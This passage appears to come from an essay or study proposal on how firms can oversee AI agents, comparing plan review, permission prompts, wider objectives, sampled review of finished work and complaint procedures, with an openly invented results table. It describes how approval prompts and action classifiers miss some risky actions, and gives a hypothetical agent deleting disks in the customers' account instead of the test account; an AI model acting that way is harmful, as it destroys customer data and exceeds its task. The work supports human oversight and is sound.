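| Moving review time from actions to plans catches more unwanted outcomes | Whether engineers spend 20 minutes per job reviewing the plan or the permission prompts | Unwanted changes left in the finished job, weighted by cost | Engineers who review prompts leave as few or fewer |
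| Extra routine approvals make employees feel more in control but do not help them catch more | Whether prompts cover only risky actions or harmless ones too | Felt control, and the share of planted dangerous actions refused | Felt control does not rise, or engineers refuse more dangerous actions |
| Widening a narrow objective prevents more harm than approving each action | A narrow or wider objective, with or without approvals | Savings, and harm that the narrow objective ignores | Approvals prevent as much harm or more |
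| Changing the objective after complaints reduces repeated errors more than correcting single cases | Which teams have someone who must answer each complaint with a change or a reason | How often errors return within three months, and any new errors | Errors return as often in both sets of teams |

Users reject plans more readily than commands, which makes the prediction about plans plausible, but the result will depend on the faults that researchers plant. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command. For example, a plan to delete idle disks from the test account may be sound, but the agent may then issue a command that names the customers' account. The engineers reviewing prompts would do better if every planted fault were of this kind, while those reviewing plans would do better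 if every fault were in the plan. Researchers should therefore copy the mix of faults in the firm's past incidents.

The study can be fairly small. If one group catches 20 per cent of the faults and the other 40 per cent, about 80 jobs in each group would give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would need more jobs if each engineer reviewed several, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

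The prediction about felt control follows most directly from Cameron's work, but Yan's result and the study of dark patterns make it look doubtful. However, Yan's sessions averaged about 11 minutes, while drivers have months to become absorbed in their work, so a study inside a firm should probably run for several weeks. Routine prompts might even help engineers catch errors by keeping them familiar with what the agent is doing.

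Testing the weak form of the claim requires a direct comparison between objectives and approvals, which researchers could make by testing both in the same experiment. In the cloud-cost example, the narrow objective could be to cut effective cost by 15 per cent, and the wider one could be to make the same cut while protecting page speed and backups. The following figures are invented to show how researchers would interpret the result.

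| Harmful changes per 100 runs | Without approvals | With approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow objective | 30 | 22 |
| Wider objective | 12 | 10 |

Widening the objective prevents 18 harmful changes when there are no approvals and 12 when there are, an average of 15. Approvals prevent eight under the narrow objective and two under the wider one, an average of five. These results would support the view that the objective matters more than approvals, but would also show that approvals are most useful when the objective is poor. Both objectives should be ones that people in the firm have seriously considered, because a deliberately foolish one would make the choice of objective look more important than it usually is.

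The study of complaints has to assign whole teams rather than individual engineers, because engineers who share an instruction file would all receive any change to it. A firm with only ten teams could detect only a large effect. It could detect smaller effects by introducing the complaint procedure to each team on a randomly chosen date and comparing that team's errors before and after.

### Practical arrangements and their costs

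A firm can improve its arrangements before these results are available. For example, the people who set the measure, those who will supervise the agent and those affected by its work could review the objective together before the agent starts. Lee and colleagues suggest three questions for such a review: where the AI sits in the chain of decisions, who will be accountable for its outputs, and what support those people will need. Engineers could also name exceptions, such as the machine used for the annual tax filing.

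Six people meeting for two hours each quarter would spend 48 working hours a year on the review. It could also delay projects, and junior staff without a works council to support them may hesitate to contradict the finance director. The time is probably easiest to justify when an agent will do thousands of similar jobs.

Reviewing finished work interrupts people less. According to Anthropic, agents at Adobe build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished changes. A firm with too much work to inspect could closely examine a random sample. Suppose agents finish 1,000 jobs a month and 20 contain a serious hidden defect. A perfect review of 100 randomly chosen jobs would have about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one defect, but would find only two of the 20 on average. If reviewers missed half the defects in the sample, the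 chance of finding any would fall to about 63 per cent.

Sampling can therefore show a firm that its instructions are faulty, but it leaves most of the current month's defects in place. Reviewers also need time to investigate properly. Several developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and a review that relied on passing tests would have missed the hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends planting errors to test reviewers but warns that such monitoring is workplace surveillance. If managers used the results to rate individual reviewers, those employees would be in the position of a platform driver too.

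Some companies require human checks only for consequential actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards for Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a web browser. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person to approve an action, or return control so that the person can change the action's details first. Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. Firms can also make more actions reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs and recycle bins wherever possible.

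It is hard to decide which actions need a check. Yan built a classifier that sorted software tools by their consequences, and simulated rules that blocked whole categories. The rules missed 14 per cent of the tools they should have blocked and stopped 4 per cent that they should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut misses to 11 per cent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 per cent. People may also want a say in decisions they could reverse. Participants in the study of dark patterns were frustrated when Operator chose among several acceptable options without asking them.

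Complaints from front-line staff can help correct the objective if they reach someone who can change it. Cameron calls for an appeals process when algorithms make decisions about workers, but an appeal may settle only one case. A bank could also record each loan refusal that staff think overlooked a medical bankruptcy, and have the team responsible for the software look for a pattern. Engineers' refusals could be used in the same way. Approvals are a poorer guide because, as Salerno and colleagues point out, repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

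This takes staff time, and confident employees will probably complain more than others. A change that helps one department may harm another. The firm could reduce these risks by sampling cases that nobody complained about and testing each change on past jobs before adopting it.
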